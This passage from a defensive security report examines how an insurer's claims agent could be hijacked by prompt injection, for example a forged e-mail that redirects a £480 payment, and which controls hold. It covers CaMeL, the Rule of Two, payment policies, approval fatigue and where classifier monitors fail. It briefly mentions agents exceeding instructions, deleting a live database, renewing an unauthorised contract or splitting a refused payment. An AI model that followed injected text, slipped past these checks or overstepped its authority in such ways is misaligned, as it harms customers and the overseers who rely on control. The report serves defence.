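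The published rates still allow a rough estimate. Suppose 50 people a year each send the insurer fifteen hostile e-mails. The insurer could expect one of them to succeed about every two years if the success rate per person is 1.0%, and twelve to succeed every year if it is 24%. That difference easily justifies changing models. An attacker who does not care which company pays has better odds because, as Anthropic points out, the same e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attacker could expect one success.

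### Guard models that check tool calls

A guard model can judge a tool call before it runs. In the agent tests described earlier, Yang found that language models used as guards missed about one harmful action in ten, and that pairs of them often missed the same ones.

Newer results cover Anthropic's auto mode, which combines probes on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous calls. In the browser test in Anthropic's July card, auto mode cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08% of attempts, with attacks succeeding in one of 129 scenarios. Mythos 5 is more capable, and 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded without auto mode. With auto mode, none succeeded against Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In this test, auto mode reduced successful attacks more than changing the model did.

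No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true share of breakable scenarios could still be about 2.3%. The testers had also developed their attacks on Opus 4.7 and not adapted them to the newer models. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier acts on outgoing actions. That is plausible, but the browser tests measured both layers together, so they cannot show whether the layers' errors are independent. The insurer would also want to know how many harmless calls auto mode blocks in claims work, where an agent changes records and moves money all day.

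The benchmark scenarios mostly involve actions that stand out from the assigned task, such as destroying data or sending it to an outsider. The plumber's case is harder for a guard to catch because paying his invoice was the assigned task, and the injected text changed only where the money went. A classifier that checks for dangerous calls would probably not stop a £480 payment on an open claim, so the insurer cannot assume that auto mode's results apply to this kind of payment.

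### Injections on public web pages

None of these tests measures how many people are trying. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, looked for attempts on the open web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion mostly static, English-language pages each month. A simple search produced mainly false alarms, because many pages that contain injected instructions are research papers and articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

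1. They searched for phrases that commonly appear in injections.
2. Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Much of what remained was not malicious. Some site owners had hidden pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and some wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

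Google classed two kinds as malicious, those that aimed to steal data and those that aimed to destroy it. It gave no count for either, but reported "a small number" of attempted thefts and several sites with commands to delete a visitor's files, which it considered unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and Google found few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

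The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give a count, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the monthly archives, which can differ by hundreds of millions of pages. The increase is a reason to repeat the scan, but it isn't enough evidence for a forecast.

The method probably misses the most skilled attempts because it starts from known phrases, and David C warns that there are endless ways to reword an injection. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also saw no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, though, which suggests that some people are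 using shared tools.

These studies suggest that OWASP's incident data contains few injections because few attackers have made a serious attempt. Google expects this to change as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their work. The insurer has less reason for comfort than the owner of a web-browsing agent. The insurer's agent reads e-mail, which neither study covered, and anyone who writes to a claims mailbox already knows that an insurer pays out money.

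## Which controls still hold when the model is fooled?

Some hostile e-mails will mislead the insurer's agent, whichever model it uses. OWASP's leaders and David C of the NCSC both advise organisations to design for that. David C would put more effort into safeguards that constrain what the system does than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He means deterministic controls, such as the £500 limit in the insurer's payment software. Ordinary software enforces these rules, and their outcome does not depend on a model's judgement.

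### What each control enforces

The table applies each control to the forged e-mail that tried to redirect the plumber's £480.

| Control | What the software enforces | Effect in the plumber's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list that denies by default | The agent can call only the tools on the list for its task | It has no tool for changing bank details |
| Policy check on every call | Each call has to satisfy written rules before it runs | The money can go only to an account in the supplier register |
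| Short-lived credential tied to the user | The key works for one handler, one claim and a few minutes | The agent cannot pay on claims the handler may not open |
| Isolation | The agent's program can reach only certain files and systems | Software that a tool downloads cannot open the claims database |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The network accepts only listed destinations | The agent cannot send the claim file to an unknown server |
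| Reversible actions | Earlier versions and pending payments stay recoverable | Staff can restore the old details and cancel a payment that is still on hold |

Denying by default matters most, according to guidance from Rittenhouse and Johnson that Help Net Security covered. The model can then make only the calls that the insurer has permitted, so it can't use a tool that a supplier adds overnight until someone at the insurer approves it. A list of forbidden calls would require the insurer to anticipate every dangerous call.

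Checking every call need not be slow. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured Progent, which applies privilege rules to each call, at 1.2 times the runtime of an undefended agent. But the protection depends on the quality of the rules. Progent let through 676 attacks in tests by *CapLite* (2026), which attributes such failures to having a model write the security rules during the task. The insurer should have people write the rules for payments and keep those rules out of the agent's reach.

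OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes how to tie credentials to a user. The application creates a token for the task, linked to the person who started it, and exchanges it for a short-lived key to one system. The keys stay outside the context window. OpenAI also warns that stopping a task may leave its keys valid, and that cancelling a key does not stop work already under way, so the insurer needs a way to stop the task and cancel its keys.

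Hiding the key from the model is not always enough. In SC Media, a writer at the security company Sophos explains that if the agent still writes the web address for each request, an attacker can get it to send the request, with the key attached, to another server. The writer proposes a sealed tool, where the agent chooses the tool and fills in a few fields, and a separate program writes the request and adds the key. Even an isolated agent can still misuse any tool it needs for its work.

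Only some actions can be reversed. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access, which would have helped when Replit's agent deleted a live database. The insurer could also hold the agent's payments for a day, but it cannot take back a claim file that a stranger has read.

### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If the context window contains text from several people, the agent should be able to do only what all of them may do:

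allowed = P(user) ∩ P(author₁) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ)

where P is the set of actions open to each person. The insurer's handler may read a claim, edit it and pay invoices. A stranger may only write to the claims mailbox. Once the agent has opened the stranger's e-mail, it can no longer change bank details or make payments. Because a sender's name is easy to forge, mail that claims to come from the plumber has to count as a stranger's unless the insurer can verify it.

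The insurer's agent could therefore no longer carry out the whole request from the last section, in which a handler asked it to deal with new mail and pay whatever was due. It could still sort the mail and draft a note for the handler. A strict reading of the rule would also stop the stage B assistant from reading the adjuster's private notes in the same session as the claimant's quote, because the claimant may not see those notes. David C applies the rule to privileged tools, which removes fewer functions but still allows the notes and the quote in the same session.

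Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, formally proves a related result, using software to check every step. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. It meets this standard if software revokes every tool an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores any of them.

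The software has to revoke the agent's e-mail tool before the agent opens the stranger's e-mail. If it revokes the tool only after the agent has opened the e-mail and then read the adjuster's notes, an injected instruction can send the notes out first. If it revokes the tool between the two reads, the notes are safe, but any customer details already in the agent's memory can still leak.

The proof assumes that trusted software carries out a plan fixed in advance and that each injected instruction causes a single call. It covers leaks but not wrong payments, although an agent without a payment tool can't make any. Dongol notes that a system that denies every call would also meet the definition, so the insurer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

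### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a coarser limit that a team can check in a few minutes. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent with all three in one session should not work unsupervised.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three-part test for data theft. The main difference is that the third property in Meta's rule includes changing records and making payments as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers the theft of the plumber's £480.

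The insurer's stage B assistant has only the first two properties, so it complies. The stage C agent has all three, so the insurer has to remove one or add supervision.

| What the insurer gives up | What the agent can still do alone | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Pay invoices from the insurer's own records and send standard letters | Reading the mailbox |
| Access to claims and payments | Read mail and send a standard acknowledgement | Looking up the claim or paying on it |
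| Unattended changes, payments and messages | Read mail and the claim, and prepare a payment | Completing the payment without a person |

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the route an attack would take. For example, the agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The insurer could instead use one session to read the mail and fill in a form, and a second to make the payment from that form. This helps only if the form has narrow fields, such as an invoice number. A free-text summary could carry an injected instruction into the second session, and a field for the account number could carry the thief's.

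The Rule of Two sorts text by whether its author is trustworthy, whereas privilege dropping depends on what that author is allowed to do. Suppose a registered repairer logs in and submits an invoice. Under the Rule of Two, if the insurer counts him as trustworthy, the agent can read the invoice and keep its access to claims and payments; otherwise, the session needs supervision. Under privilege dropping, the agent can record the invoice, because the repairer is entitled to submit one, but cannot pay it. The insurer could combine the two by treating all outsiders as untrustworthy except repairers whose identity it can verify, and using privilege dropping to limit what the agent can do after reading those repairers' text. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or false answers, so it only supplements least privilege.

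### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Both rules make an agent safer by taking functions away. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published with colleagues in 2025, tries to keep more of them. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. If the insurer's handler asks the agent to pay the invoice in the plumber's latest e-mail, the steps are:

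1. A privileged model receives the handler's request but not the e-mail. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs information from the e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns values in a fixed format.
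4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The privileged model never sees the value itself.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The program might look like this:

```
mail = read_latest_mail(claim)
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", mail)
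pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the e-mail cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the program is complete before anything reads the e-mail. But it can make the quarantined model return the thief's account number, and the third line would then pay that account. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that his 2023 design had this flaw, because it separated the two models but did not label the data.

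The labels follow the data through the program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds, which record whether a value is trustworthy and who may see it. If the program computes z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so z is no more trustworthy than the worse of its inputs and no more public than the more private one. The account number comes from the e-mail and keeps that source. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that permits a transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data. Under this rule, the interpreter would refuse to pay the thief.

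It would also refuse to pay the honest plumber, whose invoice arrived by e-mail too. The insurer therefore needs an exception, which might be to take the account number from its supplier register and accept an amount from the e-mail only if it is within the adjuster's estimate. Each exception gives outsiders back a little influence, and the insurer has to decide how much it can tolerate. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists how to relax labels safely as an open problem in the field.

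### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Several papers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *DRIFT* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o mini. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) split the benchmark's tools among several agents and tested five models.

| Test | Measure | Undefended | With CaMeL |
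|---|---|---|---|
| *DRIFT* | Attacks that succeed | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| *DRIFT* | Tasks completed | 48.3% | 35.4% |
| *DRIFT* | Tokens used | 0.82 million | 6.09 million |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Attacks that succeed, average | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| *CapLite* | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |

*CapLite*, which focuses on small models, also found that only 20 of 13,935 attacks got past CaMeL. *DRIFT* and *CapLite* both propose rival methods, so neither team had a reason to overstate CaMeL's security. Near-zero attack success rates from separate teams are good evidence that the separation works against the attacks in these benchmarks.

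There is less evidence about how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9% average, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test, so GPT-5.5 may have done well mainly because the benchmark's attacks are weak.

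CaMeL still needs testing against adaptive attackers, because the case for it currently rests more on its design than on attempts to break it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one defence that works outside the model and found that attack success stayed low, at 2.6% with an adaptive attacker and 4.2% without one. These results are preliminary and come from a very small sample, and the paper leaves CaMeL for future work.

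CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If the insurer's agent could complete 80 tasks in 100 without CaMeL, a loss of 13.4 points would mean handlers had to do about 33 themselves instead of 20. These tests measured only the loss from fixing the plan in advance. They used no data policies, which would block some further requests.

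Estimates of the extra computation vary with the model and the counting method. CaMeL used about 7 times as many tokens in *DRIFT*, 3.3 times as many in *CapLite*, and 2.8 times as many input tokens for the median task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In *AttriGuard* (2026), the average task took 105 seconds with one model and 165 with another, 10 to 100 times as long as without a defence. A delay of two or three minutes doesn't matter when the insurer pays invoices overnight, but a customer in a chat window would probably give up waiting.

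### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

CaMeL works best when the privileged model can write the plan without seeing the data. That is difficult if a handler asks the agent to deal with whatever mail has arrived, because it may contain an invoice, a complaint or a new address. The plan needs a branch for each, and a false statement in the mail can then determine which branch runs.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Hidden instructions could not add new actions, but a fake pop-up could still lead an agent along an existing branch to a malicious website.

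The guarantee can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents, each running CaMeL separately, a request to summarise data on job applicants and send it to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction, and the second put a summary of it into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and e-mailed the data to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, which sends instructions and data through separate channels, blocked every attack in their benchmark but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

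CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a duty that covers the whole task, such as "after every payment, notify the repairer at the address on file". CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the complete plan for such duties before any tool runs. If the plan fails, CaMeLoT returns the problem to the privileged model, which tries to fix the plan. The check includes paths the program may never take, so it can reject some safe plans.

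### Simpler designs and other ways to track data

Many tasks do not need all of CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design limits an agent to certain kinds of task.

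| Design | How the insurer could use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list, such as "show claim status", and never sees the result | It chooses the wrong item |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens any mail | The mail changes what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only "invoice" or "not an invoice" | A document gets itself misclassified |
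| Dual model | A model without tools extracts a value, which the planning model handles without seeing it | The value is false |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The mail changes the data in the program |
| Context minimisation | The application turns a customer's question into a database query, then removes the question before the model replies | The query itself is wrong |

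The insurer could use an action selector for most questions about claim status and map-reduce for sorting mail. Neither needs a labelling system. In the map-reduce design, a hostile e-mail can affect only its own classification, which the sender could also do by attaching a real invoice.

Other systems track how data moves while an agent runs. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data and hides untrusted results from the planning model, but it plans one action at a time, which gives it more room to adapt. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys newer systems, including Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

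*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a software rule that resembles Willison's three-part test. The agent may read any file, but it can no longer send e-mail once both untrusted and sensitive data have entered its context. All five attacks succeeded when only the prompt told the model not to leak data, and none succeeded under the rule, though five trials are far too few to estimate a success rate.

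### A policy for the £500 payment tool

The insurer can protect its payments without CaMeL if the payment software applies a written policy. This follows OpenAI's advice to place a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The software pays only if the request meets all five rules. Otherwise it refuses, records which rule failed and passes the request to a handler.

1. The credential belongs to a handler assigned to this claim and has not expired.
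2. The claim is open, and the invoice is on it and unpaid.
3. The account is the repairer's account in the supplier register, and nobody has changed it in the past 30 days.
4. The amount matches the invoice and does not exceed the adjuster's estimate for the work.
5. The payment does not take the agent's total above £500 for the claim or £5,000 for the day.

Suppose the agent makes a genuine request to pay the plumber, and another time the forged e-mail tricks it into requesting the same payment to the thief's account.

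| Rule | £480 to the plumber's usual account | £480 to the account in the forged e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | Valid for this handler and claim | Valid for this handler and claim |
| 2. Invoice | On the claim and unpaid | On the claim and unpaid |
| 3. Account | In the register, unchanged for two years | Not in the register |
| 4. Amount | Invoice £480, estimate £520 | Invoice £480, estimate £520 |
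| 5. Totals | £480 on the claim, £2,380 for the day | £480 on the claim, £2,380 for the day |
| Result | Paid | Refused under rule 3 |

The policy can separate these requests, which a filter on the tool calls cannot do, because the payment software looks up the account in a record the stranger has not touched. If the plumber has really changed banks, he has to wait 30 days or speak to a handler, who can make the payment herself.

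The agent must not be able to alter the records the policy relies on. If it could edit the supplier register or the adjuster's estimate, a hostile e-mail could make it change the record and then pay. The 30-day rule partly protects the register, but nothing in the policy protects the estimate. The insurer should therefore let the agent add notes to a claim but give it read-only access to the register and the estimate. The software also has to check the totals and reserve the money in one step, or two simultaneous requests for £480 could each pass the check against the £500 limit.

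The policy still allows wrong payments. A registered plumber can bill £480 for work worth £300, because the bill is below the £520 estimate. He can also bill for a repair he never made. The agent can pay a valid invoice that the handler meant to withhold during a dispute. A thief who persuades staff to add a false repairer to the register also gets past rule 3. The policy limits losses to £5,000 a day, but they could reach £1.25 million if nobody noticed for 250 working days.

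In a similar example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The insurer can reduce this risk by issuing a credential for one named invoice instead of for payments in general.

The same precision matters when a person approves a payment. Dongol compares approving a tool with approving an exact call. If the handler's approval covers any single payment, an injected request can use it first, and the software then refuses the genuine one. If the approval fixes the account and the amount, an injected request can make only the payment the handler has already accepted.

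### Are these controls practical?

The argument against strict controls is that people stop using the tools they protect. The Sophos writer reports seeing pilot projects fail because the agents had too little freedom to be useful. OpenAI warns that awkward controls can push staff towards tools with less oversight, as with the handler who pasted a burglary report into a free chatbot. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with access rules, and he is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about them.

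Willison, by contrast, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. That standard is too strict for harms the insurer can absorb, since a filter that misses one rude message in a hundred is still useful. It is a fair standard for a tool that can send out claim files or pay money, where one successful attack may be expensive and irreversible.

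Strict controls disrupt legitimate work less when that work is predictable. Repair invoices nearly all follow the same steps, so the payment policy would block few honest requests, and a handler can deal with those. Letters from distressed customers vary far more, and a fixed plan would often fail. For these letters, the insurer can give the agent more freedom to read and draft, provided that session cannot access payments or send anything by itself.

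Controls in mainstream products are uneven. According to the 2026 Sophos article, none of Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model design. Most agent software included some form of isolation, but it was often off by default, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw. The article identifies open-source tools that keep credentials away from the model, but no single project that supplies complete sealed tools.

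Policy engines are easier to obtain. Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar and Open Policy Agent for applying rules to tool calls at scale, and the insurer could enforce its payment rules without a new kind of AI product. The Sophos survey mostly covers tools for programmers, and these products change quickly. An insurer buying a claims agent should therefore ask the vendor to show the system refusing a payment with the model's own refusals and the filters switched off.

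## Can human approval and monitoring catch what remains?

The insurer's payment policy refuses some honest requests, which a claims handler then has to decide. It also lets through some wrong payments, which someone has to notice afterwards. Both tasks depend on people with limited time, and nearly everything they check is in order.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the payment software blocks the £480 payment to the thief's account and passes it to a handler, whose screen shows only "Pay the plumber's invoice?" The invoice is real and unpaid, so she has no reason to say no. To decide properly, she needs to see the exact action, its source, its effect and whether anyone can undo it.

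| What she needs | What the screen should show |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay £480 to an account ending 4417 |
| Source | The account number comes from an e-mail that arrived this morning from an unverified sender |
| Effect | The plumber's registered account receives nothing, and the claim shows his invoice as paid |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, until the payment leaves at 10 a.m. tomorrow |

Ordinary software should fill in these lines from its own records, because a fooled agent may describe the payment wrongly. If the account or the amount changes after she approves, the software has to require a new approval.

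Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke limits the user had set. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
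| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. A handler who sees one unsafe request a month would probably do worse.

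Most current products offer less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

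One remedy is to run the command in an isolated copy first and show what changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a deployment tool. The command matched the request exactly, but the tool also overwrote a source file, and this was visible only in the report of its effects. The insurer could similarly show a handler the claim record before and after a proposed change.

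### How approval becomes routine

The most detailed evidence on approval fatigue concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their attention.

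Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

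Anthropic built a classifier to replace many of these requests. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Professionals with more to lose might catch more than 13.6%, but the decline over a session is hard to dismiss. It also fits how people behave when they can choose. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

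People can also be busy reviewing without checking what matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a programming agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones and stayed confident. The insurer can make some faults visible by showing a failed check, such as "account not in supplier register", above the approval button.

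Asking people for approval less often is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group, who first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", saw fewer requests (10.9 on average) but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

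The standing rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Standing rules reduce risk only if people are willing to choose "never". Some of the approvals were reasonable, though. For example, most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly harmful.

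The insurer should not create such rules automatically from a handler's past approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent refused permission to pay the plumber's £1,400 invoice in full might try three smaller payments.

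### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode first applies fixed rules, which allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A classifier evaluates the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a document therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decisions.

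The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. A slower second check of the flagged calls reduced that to 0.4%. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks a person.

Estimates of how much it misses vary widely. Anthropic reports four of the figures below, including one from attacks by Apollo Research, a UK safety company. The last comes from a test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

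| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Commands in the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous permission scenarios | 81% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how obvious the danger was. The 81% is a second-hand figure from a test that concentrated on ambiguous cases, so it doesn't estimate everyday performance. It also includes risky file edits that the fixed rules allowed before the classifier could see them. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

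In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Asking an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history, nor does a handler at the insurer who writes "sort out this claim" give it permission to reject the claim.

Anthropic accepts that hiding tool results from the classifier also makes it harder to tell where a value came from. In the plumber's case, the classifier would not receive the e-mail that supplied the account number, so the insurer still needs its payment policy.

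Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But by November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Agents built with Anthropic's developer kit still start with manual approval.

### How many requests the insurer can review

Suppose the stage C agent makes 400 requests a day and a handler needs two minutes for each:

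400 × 2 = 800 minutes, or 13 hours 20 minutes

That is nearly two full-time jobs. If handlers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch about one dangerous request in seven. The testers' refusal rate had fallen to about 5% by their fiftieth request, which a handler would reach after 100 minutes.

ASD's ACSC recommends that designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need approval, after classifying them by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The insurer might divide its 400 requests like this:

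| Request | Per day | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note or change a claim's status | 230 | Staff can restore the earlier version | Software |
| Send a standard letter to the address on file | 112 | Fixed wording, known recipient | Software |
| Pay an invoice that meets all five payment rules | 18 | Small, and on hold for a day | Software |
| Send a free-text e-mail to an outsider | 24 | Nobody can recall it | A person |
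| Pay an invoice that fails a rule | 12 | Large sum or unknown account | A person |
| Reject or close a claim | 4 | Serious for the customer | A person |

The last three rows contain 40 requests, which take 80 minutes at the old pace. The insurer could instead allow five minutes for each and check a random 18 of the 360 automatic actions afterwards:

40 × 5 + 18 × 2 = 236 minutes

Each risky request would then get more than twice as much attention, while total review time would fall to less than a third of the original. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the automatic actions would have to come from sessions that had not read email from outsiders.

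This division depends on the insurer classifying the actions correctly. A status change looks reversible, but if it triggers a letter telling the customer the claim has failed, a person should approve it. The insurer should also measure its reviewers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with a wrong account number. If handlers approve most of these, the insurer should improve the screen or reduce the number of requests before it relies on their approval.

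Approving individual steps is only one form of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Watching is practical for a programmer with one agent on her screen, but the insurer's agent processes claims all day, so the insurer depends more on the agent's logs.

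### What to log

| Record | What it contains | Question it answers in the plumber's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The handler's request, and the versions of the system prompt and model | Did anyone ask for this payment? |
| Retrieved sources | Each document's identifier, author and time of arrival | Where did the account number come from? |
| Tool calls | The exact request and its result | Where did the money go? |
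| Identity | The handler, the agent and the credential | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Refusals | Calls blocked by a rule, a filter or a person | Has anyone tried this before? |

Refusals are the easiest events to leave out of a log, because nothing happened. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed calls can reveal it early. If the payment software refuses three unknown accounts on three claims in one morning, someone may be testing the agent. The insurer should investigate the e-mails behind those requests before the sender finds an approach that works. An attacker who has practised on a similar system may cause no refusals, so a log with no refusals is only weak evidence of safety.

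In the guidance covered by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning alerts for unusual behaviour, because models of human behaviour don't fit agents. Simple alerts, such as one for every payment to an unregistered account, can work from the first day.

Agent logs are hard to read even when they are complete. ASD's ACSC describes them as long, repetitive and loosely structured, and notes that when several agents share a task, the record is split across different places. The same prompt can also lead to different actions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce what happened.

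A raw trace can be too long for a person to review. In the coding tests in *Shall We Approve?*, the median raw trace was 62.5 KB, or roughly 10,000 words, while a report of the effects took 0.9 KB, or about 150 words. The insurer should give each request one identifier that appears in every system's log, and put a short record of the request's effects above the full trace. The format of a summary also matters. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested three kinds with 12 people, who found the most errors with a specification summary and the fewest with a flowchart.

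The agent must have no way to alter or delete these logs.

### The privacy cost of full logging

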